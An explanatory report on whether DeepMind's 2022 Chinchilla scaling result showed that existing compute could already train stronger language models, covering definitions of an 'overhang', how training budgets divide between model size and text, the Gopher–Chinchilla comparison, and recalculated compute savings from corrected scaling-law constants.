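# Did the 2022 Chinchilla result show that existing computers could already train stronger models?

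## What an overhang is, and how a training budget is divided

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a large amount of text. In March 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory in London, reported that the largest such models were too big for the amount of text used to train them. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) supported this by comparing a new model, Chinchilla, with DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, and the researchers trained it on over four times as much text with the same amount of computation. It did better than Gopher on nearly every test.

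The improvement did not require faster chips or a new kind of network. DeepMind could have trained something like Chinchilla in the first place, at roughly the same cost, if it had known that the smaller model would perform better. So existing computers could apparently have produced stronger models already, though it was unclear how much stronger. The new recipe also called for far more text, and a shortage of it might block the much larger training runs that rich companies could already afford.

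Both questions mattered to people who worry about sudden jumps in AI ability. Counting chips and dollars gives some warning of an advance that requires more of them, but not of one that comes from correcting a mistake in how models are trained. People worried about such jumps already called this dangerous situation an "overhang", though they did not all mean the same thing by it.

### The word before 2022

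Anders Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises a talk he gave with Carl Shulman on how the arrival of human-level AI might go. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level system will run on about the largest machine its builders can afford, few spare machines will be available for copies, and further growth will have to wait for more chips. If software is the bottleneck, chips will keep getting cheaper for years after they are good enough, so when someone finds the right algorithm, there will be plenty of hardware to run many copies, or faster and bigger versions. Sandberg called that surplus a "hardware overhang".

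He thought the software case was the dangerous one because most societies would be unprepared, there would be little time to make the systems docile, and whoever got there first would have strong reasons to compromise on safety. He also thought preparing for it was nearly impossible, since most groups would by definition not see it coming. Muehlhauser and Bostrom's *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) describes the same scenario, in which AIs quickly come to outnumber humans. *Hardware overhang*, an entry by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, defines the term similarly, as already having enough hardware to run many powerful systems by the time the software arrives.

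In all of these accounts, the surplus hardware is for *running* a finished AI. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang*, a wiki entry on a forum where much of this discussion took place, defines the term more broadly, as any case where new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. Its example is a benchmark problem in production planning that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000. Very roughly, then, a 1988 computer could have solved the problem tens of thousands of times faster with the 2003 algorithms.

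The version that shaped the debate about Chinchilla dates from July 2020, two months after OpenAI published its model GPT-3. In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Andy Jones (2020) defined an overhang as a state in which people have been able to build transformative AI (AI that would remake the economy) for quite some time but haven't because nobody has realised it is possible. When somebody does realise it, the resulting system is "a lot more capable than everyone expected." Jones worried that an overhang already existed. GPT-3 had cost very little by the standards of the biggest technology companies, and Jones expected it to trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies like Google and Facebook within months.

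Jones's argument differs from Sandberg's. Sandberg had stressed that a billionfold growth in hardware since 1970 had done little for machine intelligence, and concluded that rare insights were the bottleneck. Jones took GPT-3 as a sign that scale itself worked, and thought only conviction was missing, because technology executives still treated language processing as "cutesy blue-sky research". The surplus Jones had in mind was for *training* a much bigger system, which nobody had yet tried to do.

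People use the term in so many senses that *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023), a short post on LessWrong, advised avoiding it or defining it every time. The post also makes a good objection to one popular definition, that an overhang exists when the world has enough hardware for human-level AI. With arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would be enough, so the definition is uninformative unless it specifies the methods. One reader replied that it still makes sense to ask whether researchers are one or a few easy insights away from needing much less compute. That seems right, and something close to it happened in 2022.

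Chinchilla was not transformative, so Jones's definition needs loosening to cover it. Here, an overhang is a state in which people could already build a much stronger system with the means available, but nobody has realised this or acted on it. The improvement has to be large because every field has small inefficiencies, and those give no reason to worry about sudden jumps.

### What goes into a training run

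A model's size, N, is the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, it contains. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and Gopher has 280 billion. Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Gopher's list had 32,000 entries, according to *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021). In one large collection of English web pages that OpenAI prepared, 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

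During training the model takes a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token on the list as the possible next one. The loss is the average error of these predictions. At a single position it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the unit is the nat. A probability of one half costs 0.69 nats and a probability of one tenth costs 2.3. A model with no idea at all, spreading its bets evenly over 32,000 tokens, would pay 10.4 every time. Lower is better, and because people's next words are not fully predictable, even a perfect model would keep some loss. (Loss is only a proxy for usefulness. Rae and colleagues found that bigger models gained most on things like reading comprehension and fact-checking, and less on logic and mathematics.)

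Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that the whole process takes. The unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out the cost of one token as follows. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by some input and adds the product to a running sum, so that is two operations per parameter, or 2N. Then comes the backward pass, which works out how the loss would change if each parameter changed a little, so that the training program knows which way to adjust it. This takes about twice as much work. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a guide by Google DeepMind researchers, traces the doubling to two separate multiplications, each as large as the one in the forward pass. One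 gives the adjustment for the layer's own parameters and the other passes the error signal back to the layer before. Together that makes 6N per token, and for D tokens:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The formula is approximate. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, it gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, while Hoffmann and colleagues report 5.76 × 10^23, about 14 per cent more. The formula leaves out part of the computation for attention, the step in which the model relates the tokens in a passage to one another. That part grows with the length of the passage, but by the guide's estimate it only equals the rest of the computation at around 64,000 tokens, for a model about 8,000 numbers wide. Gopher was twice as wide and handled 2,048 tokens at a time, so the omission is minor. The formula also assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. Some newer designs, called mixture-of-experts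 models, use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so for them N must count only the active parameters.

In practice, a laboratory knows C first, because it has a fixed number of chips for a fixed number of weeks. EleutherAI's *Transformer Math 101* (2023) sets 6ND equal to the number of chips, times the speed they actually achieve, times the length of the run. A thousand Nvidia A100 chips running for thirty days at 120 trillion operations per second each, which EleutherAI gives as a realistic speed, perform about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. That is almost exactly what the formula gives for GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens.

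But the same month on the same chips would also pay for a model half as big. Halve N to 87.5 billion, double D to 600 billion, and the product does not change:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 6 × 87.5 billion × 600 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23

So the budget fixes only the product of model size and amount of text, and the laboratory chooses how to divide it. A smaller model is also easier to run. Generating a token with a finished model takes only the forward pass, about 2N operations, so a model half the size needs half as much computation, and the same chips can run twice as many copies. Anyone who shares Sandberg's worry about a sudden population of AIs would see that as a drawback.

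A very uneven division of the budget gives a high loss. A tiny model can't store much of what is in the text, however much it trains on, and a gigantic model trained on only a little text has hardly begun to learn. Kaplan and colleagues found that returns diminish whenever either N or D stays fixed while the other grows. Each budget therefore has a best division somewhere between these extremes, and researchers call a model with that N and that D compute-optimal. A model trained on too few tokens for its size, compared with the best division, is undertrained. Finding the best division for a giant model by training dozens of giants would take too much compute, so researchers train many small models, fit a scaling law (a formula that predicts loss from N, D or C), and extrapolate. Kaplan and colleagues had published such a law in 2020, and according to that law, most of any extra compute should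 go towards making the model larger.

D counts the tokens that pass through the model during training, so a book that goes through twice counts twice. This will matter when text becomes scarce. One full pass over a collection is an epoch. DeepMind gathered about 2.35 trillion tokens for Gopher but, according to Rae and colleagues, used 12.8 per cent of them, far less than one epoch.

In 2021, developers normally used a larger training budget to build a larger model. Jurassic-1 had 178 billion parameters, Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, by Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion. Each was trained on about 300 billion tokens, the same as GPT-3 the year before.

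### Three claims under one word

Someone who says that Chinchilla revealed an overhang might mean any of these:

- The compute that OpenAI had already spent on GPT-3, or DeepMind on Gopher, could have produced a better model.
- Companies could at once have bought far more compute than anyone had yet spent on a training run.
- Text would run out before companies could put that money to use.

Chinchilla bears directly only on the claim about GPT-3 and Gopher. That claim comes close to the wiki's sense of an overhang, in which a better method gets more out of the same machines. The natural measure is the compute saving, the factor by which a laboratory could cut its compute and still reach the same loss by dividing the budget better. A factor of 100 would be the kind of gain Jones feared, but 1.2 would be only a modest improvement. A laboratory can make this saving only once, because after it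 has found the best division, changing the division can't save any more compute.

Jones was concerned with buying more compute. A spending overhang is the gap between what laboratories had spent on training runs and what rich companies could already have spent, and it would have existed even if nobody had trained Chinchilla. The evidence on it comes from company budgets and the chip market. Jones also saw two possible obstacles besides money. Several companies attempting a hundredfold scale-up at the same time could use up Nvidia's supply of data-centre chips, and connecting hundreds of thousands of chips for one run might be a serious problem.

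If the claim about text holds, there is a data bottleneck, meaning that a lack of suitable text, rather than compute or money, limits the next model. Much of a spending overhang would then be unusable, at least for training on text, because a company could buy the chips but have no new text to train on. Jones considered this in 2020 and thought a lack of text was unlikely to be the limit.

The better division makes the text problem worse. Under the 2020 scaling law, the best amount of text (D) grew only as compute (C) to the power 0.27, so a run with a hundred times the compute needed about 3.5 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, so the same increase in compute requires ten times the parameters and ten times the text. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so a run with a hundred times its compute would need 14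 trillion, about six times everything DeepMind had gathered for Gopher.

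## Gopher and Chinchilla: one compute budget divided in two ways

Rae and colleagues trained six models on 300 billion tokens each, ranging from 44 million parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, and plotted their error against their size on logarithmic axes. From 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, the points lay close to a straight line. Gopher was about forty times larger than the next model down, and its point was clearly off that line. Rae and colleagues wrote that either Gopher was under-trained or the trend changed at that scale.

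Hoffmann and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on Gopher, then trained small models and extrapolated from the results to estimate how best to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training data.

### Four hundred small models

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" reports results from over 400 models, with about 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Even the largest had only about a seventeenth as many parameters as Gopher.

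A training program adjusts a model's parameters in steps, and the learning rate sets their size. The steps usually get smaller towards the end so that the model settles. Hoffmann and colleagues lowered the learning rate tenfold over each run, on a schedule fitted to that run's length. They also tried schedules that were too long, so that training ended while the steps were still large. When a schedule was more than 25 per cent too long, the final loss was noticeably worse. A short run on a long run's schedule therefore looks worse than it should. This is one reason why Kaplan and colleagues, who had used a single schedule for all their models, favoured larger models over more text.

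The researchers could measure each model's performance by its loss on the training text because they had far more text than any of these runs needed, so a model was nearly always predicting text it had not yet been trained on.

### Three ways to find the best division

The envelope method starts from a fixed set of model sizes. The researchers trained four versions of each size, the longest on 16 times as many tokens as the shortest, and plotted each run's loss against the compute used so far. The lower edge of these curves shows the best loss that any model reached for each amount of compute. Small models form this edge at low compute, and larger models form it as compute grows. At 1,500 points along the edge, the researchers recorded the best model's size and the number of tokens it had been trained on, then fitted power laws to the results. The best model size N and the best number of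 training tokens D both grew as compute C to the power 0.50.

The equal-compute method fixes the budget instead. The researchers chose nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP and, for each, trained models of many sizes on as many tokens as the budget allowed. At each budget, loss plotted against model size forms a U-shaped curve, because some models are too small to do well and others are too big to get enough text. The researchers fitted a parabola to the points to find the size with the lowest loss. The nine minima again lie close to a power law, with exponents of 0.49 for N and 0.51 for D.

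For the formula method they took the final losses from both sets of runs and fitted one equation to all of them:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would keep. The second term is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. The researchers chose the five constants so that the equation came as close as possible to the losses they had observed. With the budget fixed, D equals C/(6N), so a bigger model shrinks the second term and swells the third. Their sum is lowest where

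α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At the best split, making the model 1 per cent bigger lowers the loss as much as the matching 1 per cent cut in text raises it. The best model size N therefore grows as compute C to the power β/(α+β), and the best amount of text D grows as C to the power α/(α+β). If loss falls equally fast with size and with text, α equals β and both exponents are one half. DeepMind's fit gave 0.46 for N and 0.54 for D.

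| Method | Exponent for N | Exponent for D | Best size for Gopher's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope of training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion |
| Equal-compute curves | 0.49 | 0.51 | 63 billion |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion |

The three confirmations are not independent, because the formula method reuses the runs of the other two and all the runs drew on the same mix of text. However, Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the equal-compute experiment on two single sources. The exponents were 0.50 and 0.50 on C4, a public collection of web pages, and 0.53 and 0.47 on computer code. The best size for Gopher's budget was 73 billion parameters on C4 and 59 billion on code, so the result does not depend much on the kind of text.

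The equal-compute method became the most popular of the three at other laboratories, but Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that the valley is not a true parabola, so the bottom of the fitted curve lands slightly to one side of the real one. The error grows when the sizes in a sweep are not centred on the valley, and DeepMind's published curves show signs of this. Czech and colleagues applied the method to data from DeepMind's runs, extended the result to Gopher's budget, and compared it with a direct fit of the formula. Judged by the direct fit, a laboratory that followed the equal-compute result would have wasted 37.9 per cent of its compute. The figure fell to 12.5 per cent after they removed the off-centre points and the budgets with no clear valley. When they refitted the formula to DeepMind's data, N now had the larger exponent, about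 0.57 compared with 0.43 for D.

So the 400 runs determine the best size only loosely. But moderate errors waste fairly little compute, because the loss changes slowly near the best size. For Llama 3, a 405-billion-parameter model from Meta, Czech and colleagues estimated that the equal-compute method overshot the best number of tokens by about 60 per cent, which wasted 6.5 per cent of the compute. DeepMind's estimates of the best size for Gopher's budget are all far below Gopher's 280 billion parameters.

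A more serious worry is how far the extrapolation reaches, since Gopher's compute was about 190 times the largest budget in the equal-compute experiment. Hoffmann and colleagues saw the best model size grow a little more slowly at their higher budgets, which suggests that a straight-line extrapolation may still recommend models that are too big.

### Twenty tokens per parameter

If model size and training text grow in proportion, the number of tokens per parameter stays the same. Hoffmann and colleagues' table for the envelope method lists 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, 205 billion for 10 billion, and 21.2 trillion for 1 trillion. This led to the rule of thumb that a compute-optimal model needs about 20 training tokens per parameter.

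Substituting the rule D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², so the best model size N is the square root of C/120. For Gopher's 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, that gives 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, almost exactly the figures for Chinchilla.

The formula method, as DeepMind first published it, gave a different result of 4.1 trillion tokens for a model of 67 billion parameters, or 61 per parameter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, refitted the formula with another group's code and got about 20. They also found that the model sizes DeepMind listed differed by up to 15 per cent from the sizes they calculated from the models' listed dimensions. They ran the fit with the listed sizes and with two recalculated versions, and the ratio stayed near 20 each time. Larger errors could have made the best ratio drift as compute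 grew, if the listed sizes had been wrong by a fixed amount or wrong in opposite directions for small and large models.

Hoffmann and colleagues give two different budgets for a model with 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3. Their text gives 4.41 × 10^24 FLOP and 4.2 trillion tokens, while their main table gives 3.85 × 10^24 FLOP and 3.7 trillion tokens. The table's figures are better to use because they come from a named method, the envelope, and work out to 21 tokens per parameter, in line with the rest of the table. The figures in the text work out to 24. GPT-3 was trained on about a twelfth of the number of tokens in the table.

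According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the rule of 20 tokens per parameter is also best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects to run its model billions of times may prefer a smaller model trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. This takes extra compute in training but saves some on every use. According to Czech and colleagues, developers usually do this for small and medium models, but still often train the largest model of a family close to the compute-optimal ratio.

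### Chinchilla against Gopher

Estimates of the best model size for Gopher's compute budget ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters. DeepMind built Chinchilla at the top of that range, with 70 billion parameters, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the choice to "dataset and computational efficiency considerations". The dataset probably mattered because a 40-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute would have needed about 2.4 trillion tokens, slightly more than the whole collection DeepMind had assembled for Gopher.

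Chinchilla and Gopher both have 80 layers, but Chinchilla's are half as wide. The number of parameters grows with the square of the width, so Chinchilla has a quarter as many.

The researchers then put Chinchilla through most of the tests that Gopher had taken. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU: exam-style questions in 57 subjects | 60.0 | 67.6 |
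| BIG-bench: 62 varied tasks | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| RACE-h: high-school reading comprehension | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| RACE-m: middle-school reading comprehension | 75.1 | 86.8 |
| TriviaQA: trivia, answered from memory | 61.3 | 72.3 |
| Natural Questions: factual questions, answered from memory | 28.2 | 35.5 |
| LAMBADA: the last word of a passage | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| HellaSwag: common-sense endings to a scene | 79.2 | 80.8 |
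| PIQA: common sense about physical objects | 81.8 | 81.8 |

The gains are large on tasks that require factual knowledge or close reading, and small on most of the common-sense tests. Rae and colleagues had found the same pattern when they compared small models with large ones.

On MMLU, guessing scores 25 per cent and human experts score an estimated 89.8, so Chinchilla closed about a quarter of the distance between Gopher and the experts. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt had published predictions from a group of competitive forecasters, who on average expected the best score to reach 57.1 per cent by June 2022 and 63.4 per cent by June 2023. Chinchilla passed the June 2023 figure in March 2022. Only part of this lead over the forecast came from how DeepMind divided its compute, because Gopher's 60.0 was already above the June 2022 figure. DeepMind had finished training Gopher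 in December 2020, a year before publishing it, so an unpublished model could already beat that figure when the forecasters made their predictions.

Chinchilla also outperformed the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on nearly all the tests where Hoffmann and colleagues had scores for both models. By the 6ND formula, training Megatron-Turing NLG took nearly 50% more compute than training Chinchilla.

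Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 MMLU subjects. It scored 32.0 per cent against Gopher's 37.0 in college mathematics, 38.6 against 43.0 in econometrics, 36.5 against 40.2 in moral scenarios and 33.3 against 35.7 in formal logic. Neither model was far above guessing on any of them. Chinchilla's losses on four BIG-bench tasks are harder to dismiss. It scored 66.2 against 83.1 on detecting dark humour, 47.6 against 63.6 on "crash blossoms" (ambiguous newspaper headlines), 47.3 against 57.6 on mathematical induction and 56.2 against 59.1 on a set of logical arguments. Hoffmann and colleagues do not explain these losses. Although Chinchilla was better at predicting text, its unprompted output was no less toxic. An automatic classifier gave it an average toxicity score of 0.087, against 0.081 for Gopher.

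Chinchilla's improvement in loss over Gopher was modest. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell from 7.75 to 7.16. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the loss fell by about 0.08 nats. Rae and colleagues reported 8.12 for Gopher on that test, which would make the drop about 0.13 nats.

### What else changed between the two models

DeepMind changed more than the division of the budget, and most of the other changes favoured Chinchilla.

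An optimiser is the rule that uses a model's errors to adjust its parameters. DeepMind trained Gopher with the optimiser Adam and Chinchilla with a variant, AdamW. In side experiments with models of 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters, AdamW gave better final results, although it overtook Adam only about 80 per cent of the way through training.

DeepMind also stored Gopher's parameters in a 16-bit number format to save memory. Rae and colleagues discovered afterwards that many adjustments were too small to register, so some parameters stayed the same for many steps and the model performed worse. For Chinchilla, DeepMind kept a more precise 32-bit copy of the parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two changes together on a model of 680 million parameters, and Chinchilla's settings clearly beat Gopher's with the same model size and training text.

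It is hard to tell how much the fault hurt Gopher. It may have hurt Gopher more than a small model, since Gopher's steps were smaller, with a peak learning rate less than half of Chinchilla's. But DeepMind stored the 7.1-billion-parameter model the same way, and that model stayed close to Rae and colleagues' straight line.

Two other changes look minor. The software that splits text into tokens no longer converted superscripts to ordinary digits, which Hoffmann and colleagues found helpful for mathematics and chemistry, and 94 per cent of the token list stayed the same. The training mix also had a slightly larger share of books and code and a slightly smaller share of web text and Wikipedia.

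The two compute budgets were only roughly equal. The 6ND formula gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10^23 for Gopher, a difference of about 17 per cent. DeepMind's blog post about the work, *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), lists 1.3 trillion training tokens for Chinchilla instead of 1.4 trillion, which would roughly halve the difference.

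Leakage also complicates the comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla. If a test passage, or something close to it, appears in the training text, a model can do well by remembering it, and Chinchilla had more chances to do so because it saw over four times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues warned about this for tests of plain text prediction, and gave more weight to MMLU and BIG-bench, where they considered leakage less of a problem. This is only partly reassuring, because Rae and colleagues had removed training documents resembling a few of their test sets, including WikiText-103 and LAMBADA, but not MMLU or BIG-bench. They argued that BIG-bench was protected in other ways, because people write its examples by hand and its organisers try to keep them away from web scrapers. Chinchilla did improve on WikiText-103 and LAMBADA. The gains were smaller than on MMLU, but these tests also measure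 different things.

DeepMind trained only one pair of models at this scale, each of them once, with no models in between. To measure how much of the 7.6-point gain on MMLU came from the new division alone, it would have had to train another 280-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens with Chinchilla's settings, which it did not do. The optimiser, the number format, the extra compute and any leakage all favour Chinchilla, so 7.6 points probably overstates the effect of the division.

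The direction of the effect is better established, because one small experiment isolates it. For a budget of 10^21 FLOP, Kaplan and colleagues' law gives an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and the envelope method gives 2.86 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of 4.74 and 2.80 billion parameters with the same batch size, learning rate and proportions, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss. The experiment used less than a five-hundredth of Gopher's compute, but together with the 400 runs it makes it very unlikely that Chinchilla did better than Gopher only because of a better optimiser and a repaired number format.

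### The text was already on hand

DeepMind trained Chinchilla on more text from MassiveText, the collection it had built for Gopher, and did not collect any new text. The last column of the table gives the number of epochs for each part.

| Part of the collection | Tokens available | Share of Chinchilla's text | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MassiveWeb (DeepMind's own selection of web pages) | 506 billion | 45% | 1.24 |
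| Books | 560 billion | 30% | 0.75 |
| C4 (public web collection) | 182 billion | 10% | 0.77 |
| News | 676 billion | 10% | 0.21 |
| GitHub (computer code) | 422 billion | 4% | 0.13 |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 1% | 3.40 |

According to Rae and colleagues, DeepMind gathered this text over several months in 2020, and finished the web and code portions that November. It trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December. Other researchers had already published AdamW. So DeepMind already had the text and methods for something close to Chinchilla when it committed its chips to Gopher. It did not know that the smaller model would be better, and it published that finding 15 months later. This fits the loose definition of an overhang in one respect, since DeepMind had the means to train a stronger model before anyone realised it. Whether the improvement was large enough to count as an overhang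 depends on how much compute the better division would have saved.

The table also shows that good text was already running short. Chinchilla was trained on the selected web pages more than once, while most of the news and nearly all of the code went unused. DeepMind could have avoided the repetition by using more news and code, but it had chosen the proportions to get good results on its tests. Before training Gopher, Rae and colleagues had compared seven mixtures of web pages, books, news and C4, and had deliberately kept code to a small share. With Chinchilla's mixture, a compute-optimal run with ten times the compute would go through the web pages almost four times and the books more than twice.

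The 400 small runs offer little guidance for that situation. None of them used more than about a fifth of the collection, and Hoffmann and colleagues say their scaling results hold as long as training does not exceed one epoch.

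## Gopher and GPT-3: how much compute the better division would have saved

Chinchilla's scores show that DeepMind could have had a better model for roughly the price of Gopher. They don't show how much cheaper a model as good as Gopher would have been, because DeepMind never trained the cheapest such model. Answering that takes a way to predict the loss of models that nobody built, and the fitted formula of Hoffmann and colleagues provides one. With the constants they published, it is

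L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The formula's first term, 1.69 nats per token, is the loss that even a perfect model would have, and the rest is reducible. Halving the size term, 406.4/N^0.34, requires a model 7.7 times larger, and halving the text term, 410.7/D^0.28, requires 12 times as many training tokens.

For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the size term is 0.052 and the text term is 0.251, for a predicted loss of 1.993. More than four fifths of Gopher's reducible loss came from too little text. For Chinchilla, the two terms are 0.083 and 0.163, for a predicted loss of 1.937. Chinchilla's smaller size raised its predicted loss slightly, but training on more text lowered it by much more.

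In *chinchilla's wild implications* (2022), the blogger nostalgebraist concluded from these numbers that a model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens could not match Chinchilla, however large it was. Making the model larger shrinks the size term towards zero, but the text term stays at 0.251, so the loss can never fall below 1.69 + 0.251 = 1.941. Chinchilla's loss is 1.937.

The margin is under 0.005 nats, which is very weak support for "never", and it does not hold up when the constants are checked more closely.

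### The cheapest way to reach Gopher's loss

Hoffmann and colleagues do not say how much compute DeepMind would have saved by matching Gopher with a better division of compute between parameters and training tokens. The savings below are this report's own calculations from the published constants. They use C = 6ND, which gives 5.04 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher.

The target is Gopher's reducible loss, 0.052 + 0.251 = 0.303. Many combinations of N and D reach it, and the cheapest is the one where 6ND is smallest. At that point the balance is the same as for the best use of a fixed budget, so

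0.34 × size term = 0.28 × text term

Since the two terms must also add up to 0.303, the size term gets 0.28/0.62 of the total, or 0.137, and the text term gets the remaining 0.166. Turning each term around gives the model:

N = (406.4/0.137)^(1/0.34) ≈ 16 billion parameters

D = (410.7/0.166)^(1/0.28) ≈ 1.3 trillion tokens

By the Chinchilla loss formula, a model that divided its compute better between size and training data would need 1.28 × 10^23 FLOP to match Gopher's loss. Gopher took 3.9 times as much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the formula so that the least compute for a loss L is 5.4 × 10^19/(L − 1.69)^6.5, which also gives about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP for Gopher's loss.

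Because of that exponent of 6.5, a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. Chinchilla's reducible loss is only 19 per cent below Gopher's, but a reduction of that size takes nearly four times the compute, even with the best division.

Still, the 16-billion-parameter model looks questionable because it would be trained on 80 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 under DeepMind's two other methods and in Chinchilla itself.

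### What was wrong with the published constants

DeepMind did not release the losses of its 400 runs, but it did plot many of them. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication by the research group Epoch AI, recovered the data from a scatter plot in DeepMind's paper. They read each run's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the colour, which is accurate to about 0.01. This gave them 245 runs. They set aside five with extremely little text for their size and fitted the same formula to the other 240:

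L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Compared with the published constants, these give a higher floor and a text term that falls much faster as D grows. They also come closer to the measured loss in 90 per cent of the runs.

Rounding was part of the problem. DeepMind's paper prints the exponent for text as 0.28, but Besiroglu and colleagues found the unrounded value, 0.2849, in comments left in the paper's source file. Because D is about 10^11, and 10^11 to the power 0.0049 is 1.13, the rounding inflates the text term by about 13 per cent. Using the unrounded constants removes most of the visible misfit.

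The rest came from the fitting program, which searches for the constants that make the total error smallest and stops when further steps seem to help too little. DeepMind had averaged the error over the runs instead of summing it. This made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped too early. One of the lead researchers at DeepMind confirmed this after Epoch AI published the first version of its replication.

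The same fault explains why DeepMind reported a suspiciously narrow range, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent for the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that an interval that narrow would take about 600,000 training runs. The program had also stopped early each time DeepMind refitted the formula to resampled data, so the estimates hardly changed. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), a paper about recovering data from charts, also finds the interval too narrow, using a separate method. It puts the width at about 0.045, more than forty times what DeepMind reported, around a central value of 0.50.

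The error doesn't undermine the main finding. The corrected constants give exponents of 0.51 for model size and 0.49 for training text, and a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the published constants gave about 70 at Chinchilla's scale. Correcting the error makes the formula agree with DeepMind's other two methods. It does change the estimated savings and nostalgebraist's conclusion, which relied on the published constants, as Besiroglu and colleagues point out.

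With the corrected constants, the loss of a model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would approach 1.949 as the model grew without limit. Chinchilla's loss is 1.974, so a model of about 2.2 trillion parameters could match it. Training that model would take nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute, which makes it impractical. DeepMind's own unrounded constants also allow a match, but only with some 120 trillion parameters.

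### The saving, recalculated

Repeating the calculation with the corrected constants gives Gopher a size term of 0.050 and a text term of 0.132, so its reducible loss is 0.182. Compute is now lowest when 0.3478 × size term = 0.3658 × text term, which splits the 0.182 into 0.094 for size and 0.089 for text. The model that matches Gopher's loss with the least compute therefore has 47 billion parameters and trains on 890 billion tokens, or 19 per parameter. Training it would take 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly half of Gopher's total.

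GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on the same amount of text as Gopher. Its predicted loss is slightly worse, at 2.009 against Gopher's 2.000. The model that matches GPT-3's predicted loss with the least compute has 41 billion parameters and is trained on 780 billion tokens. Training it takes 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, against 3.15 × 10^23 for GPT-3. The table also includes Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens. For each model, the table gives the factor by which the laboratory could have cut its compute and kept the same predicted loss.

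| Model | Published constants | DeepMind's constants before rounding | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Gopher | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 6.3 | 4.9 | 2.9 |

Correcting the formula roughly halves the saving, and undoing the rounding alone accounts for a good part of that change. The corrected column deserves the most weight because its constants fit the runs better and agree with the other two methods. They also put Chinchilla almost exactly at the best division for its budget, whereas the published constants imply that it wasted about a sixth of its compute.

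The compute saving grows down the table because developers kept adding parameters while the training text stayed at about 300 billion tokens. If they had continued, each new model would have been more wasteful than the last. The waste was still modest when DeepMind noticed it. Gopher took 920 hours to train, so DeepMind could have trained a model with the same loss in about 460 hours on the same chips, if the chips ran equally efficiently.

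Two other groups have estimated how much compute the better division saves, both using DeepMind's published formula. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, published a month before the replication, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated a saving of two to four times at the scale of the largest models. They took the lowest loss that the 2020 scaling law predicts for a given amount of compute, then calculated how much compute would be needed to reach the same loss under DeepMind's formula. The saving was 1.75 times at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and four times at the scale of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model. They stopped at PaLM because it was probably designed before DeepMind's result was known, while later very large models probably were not.

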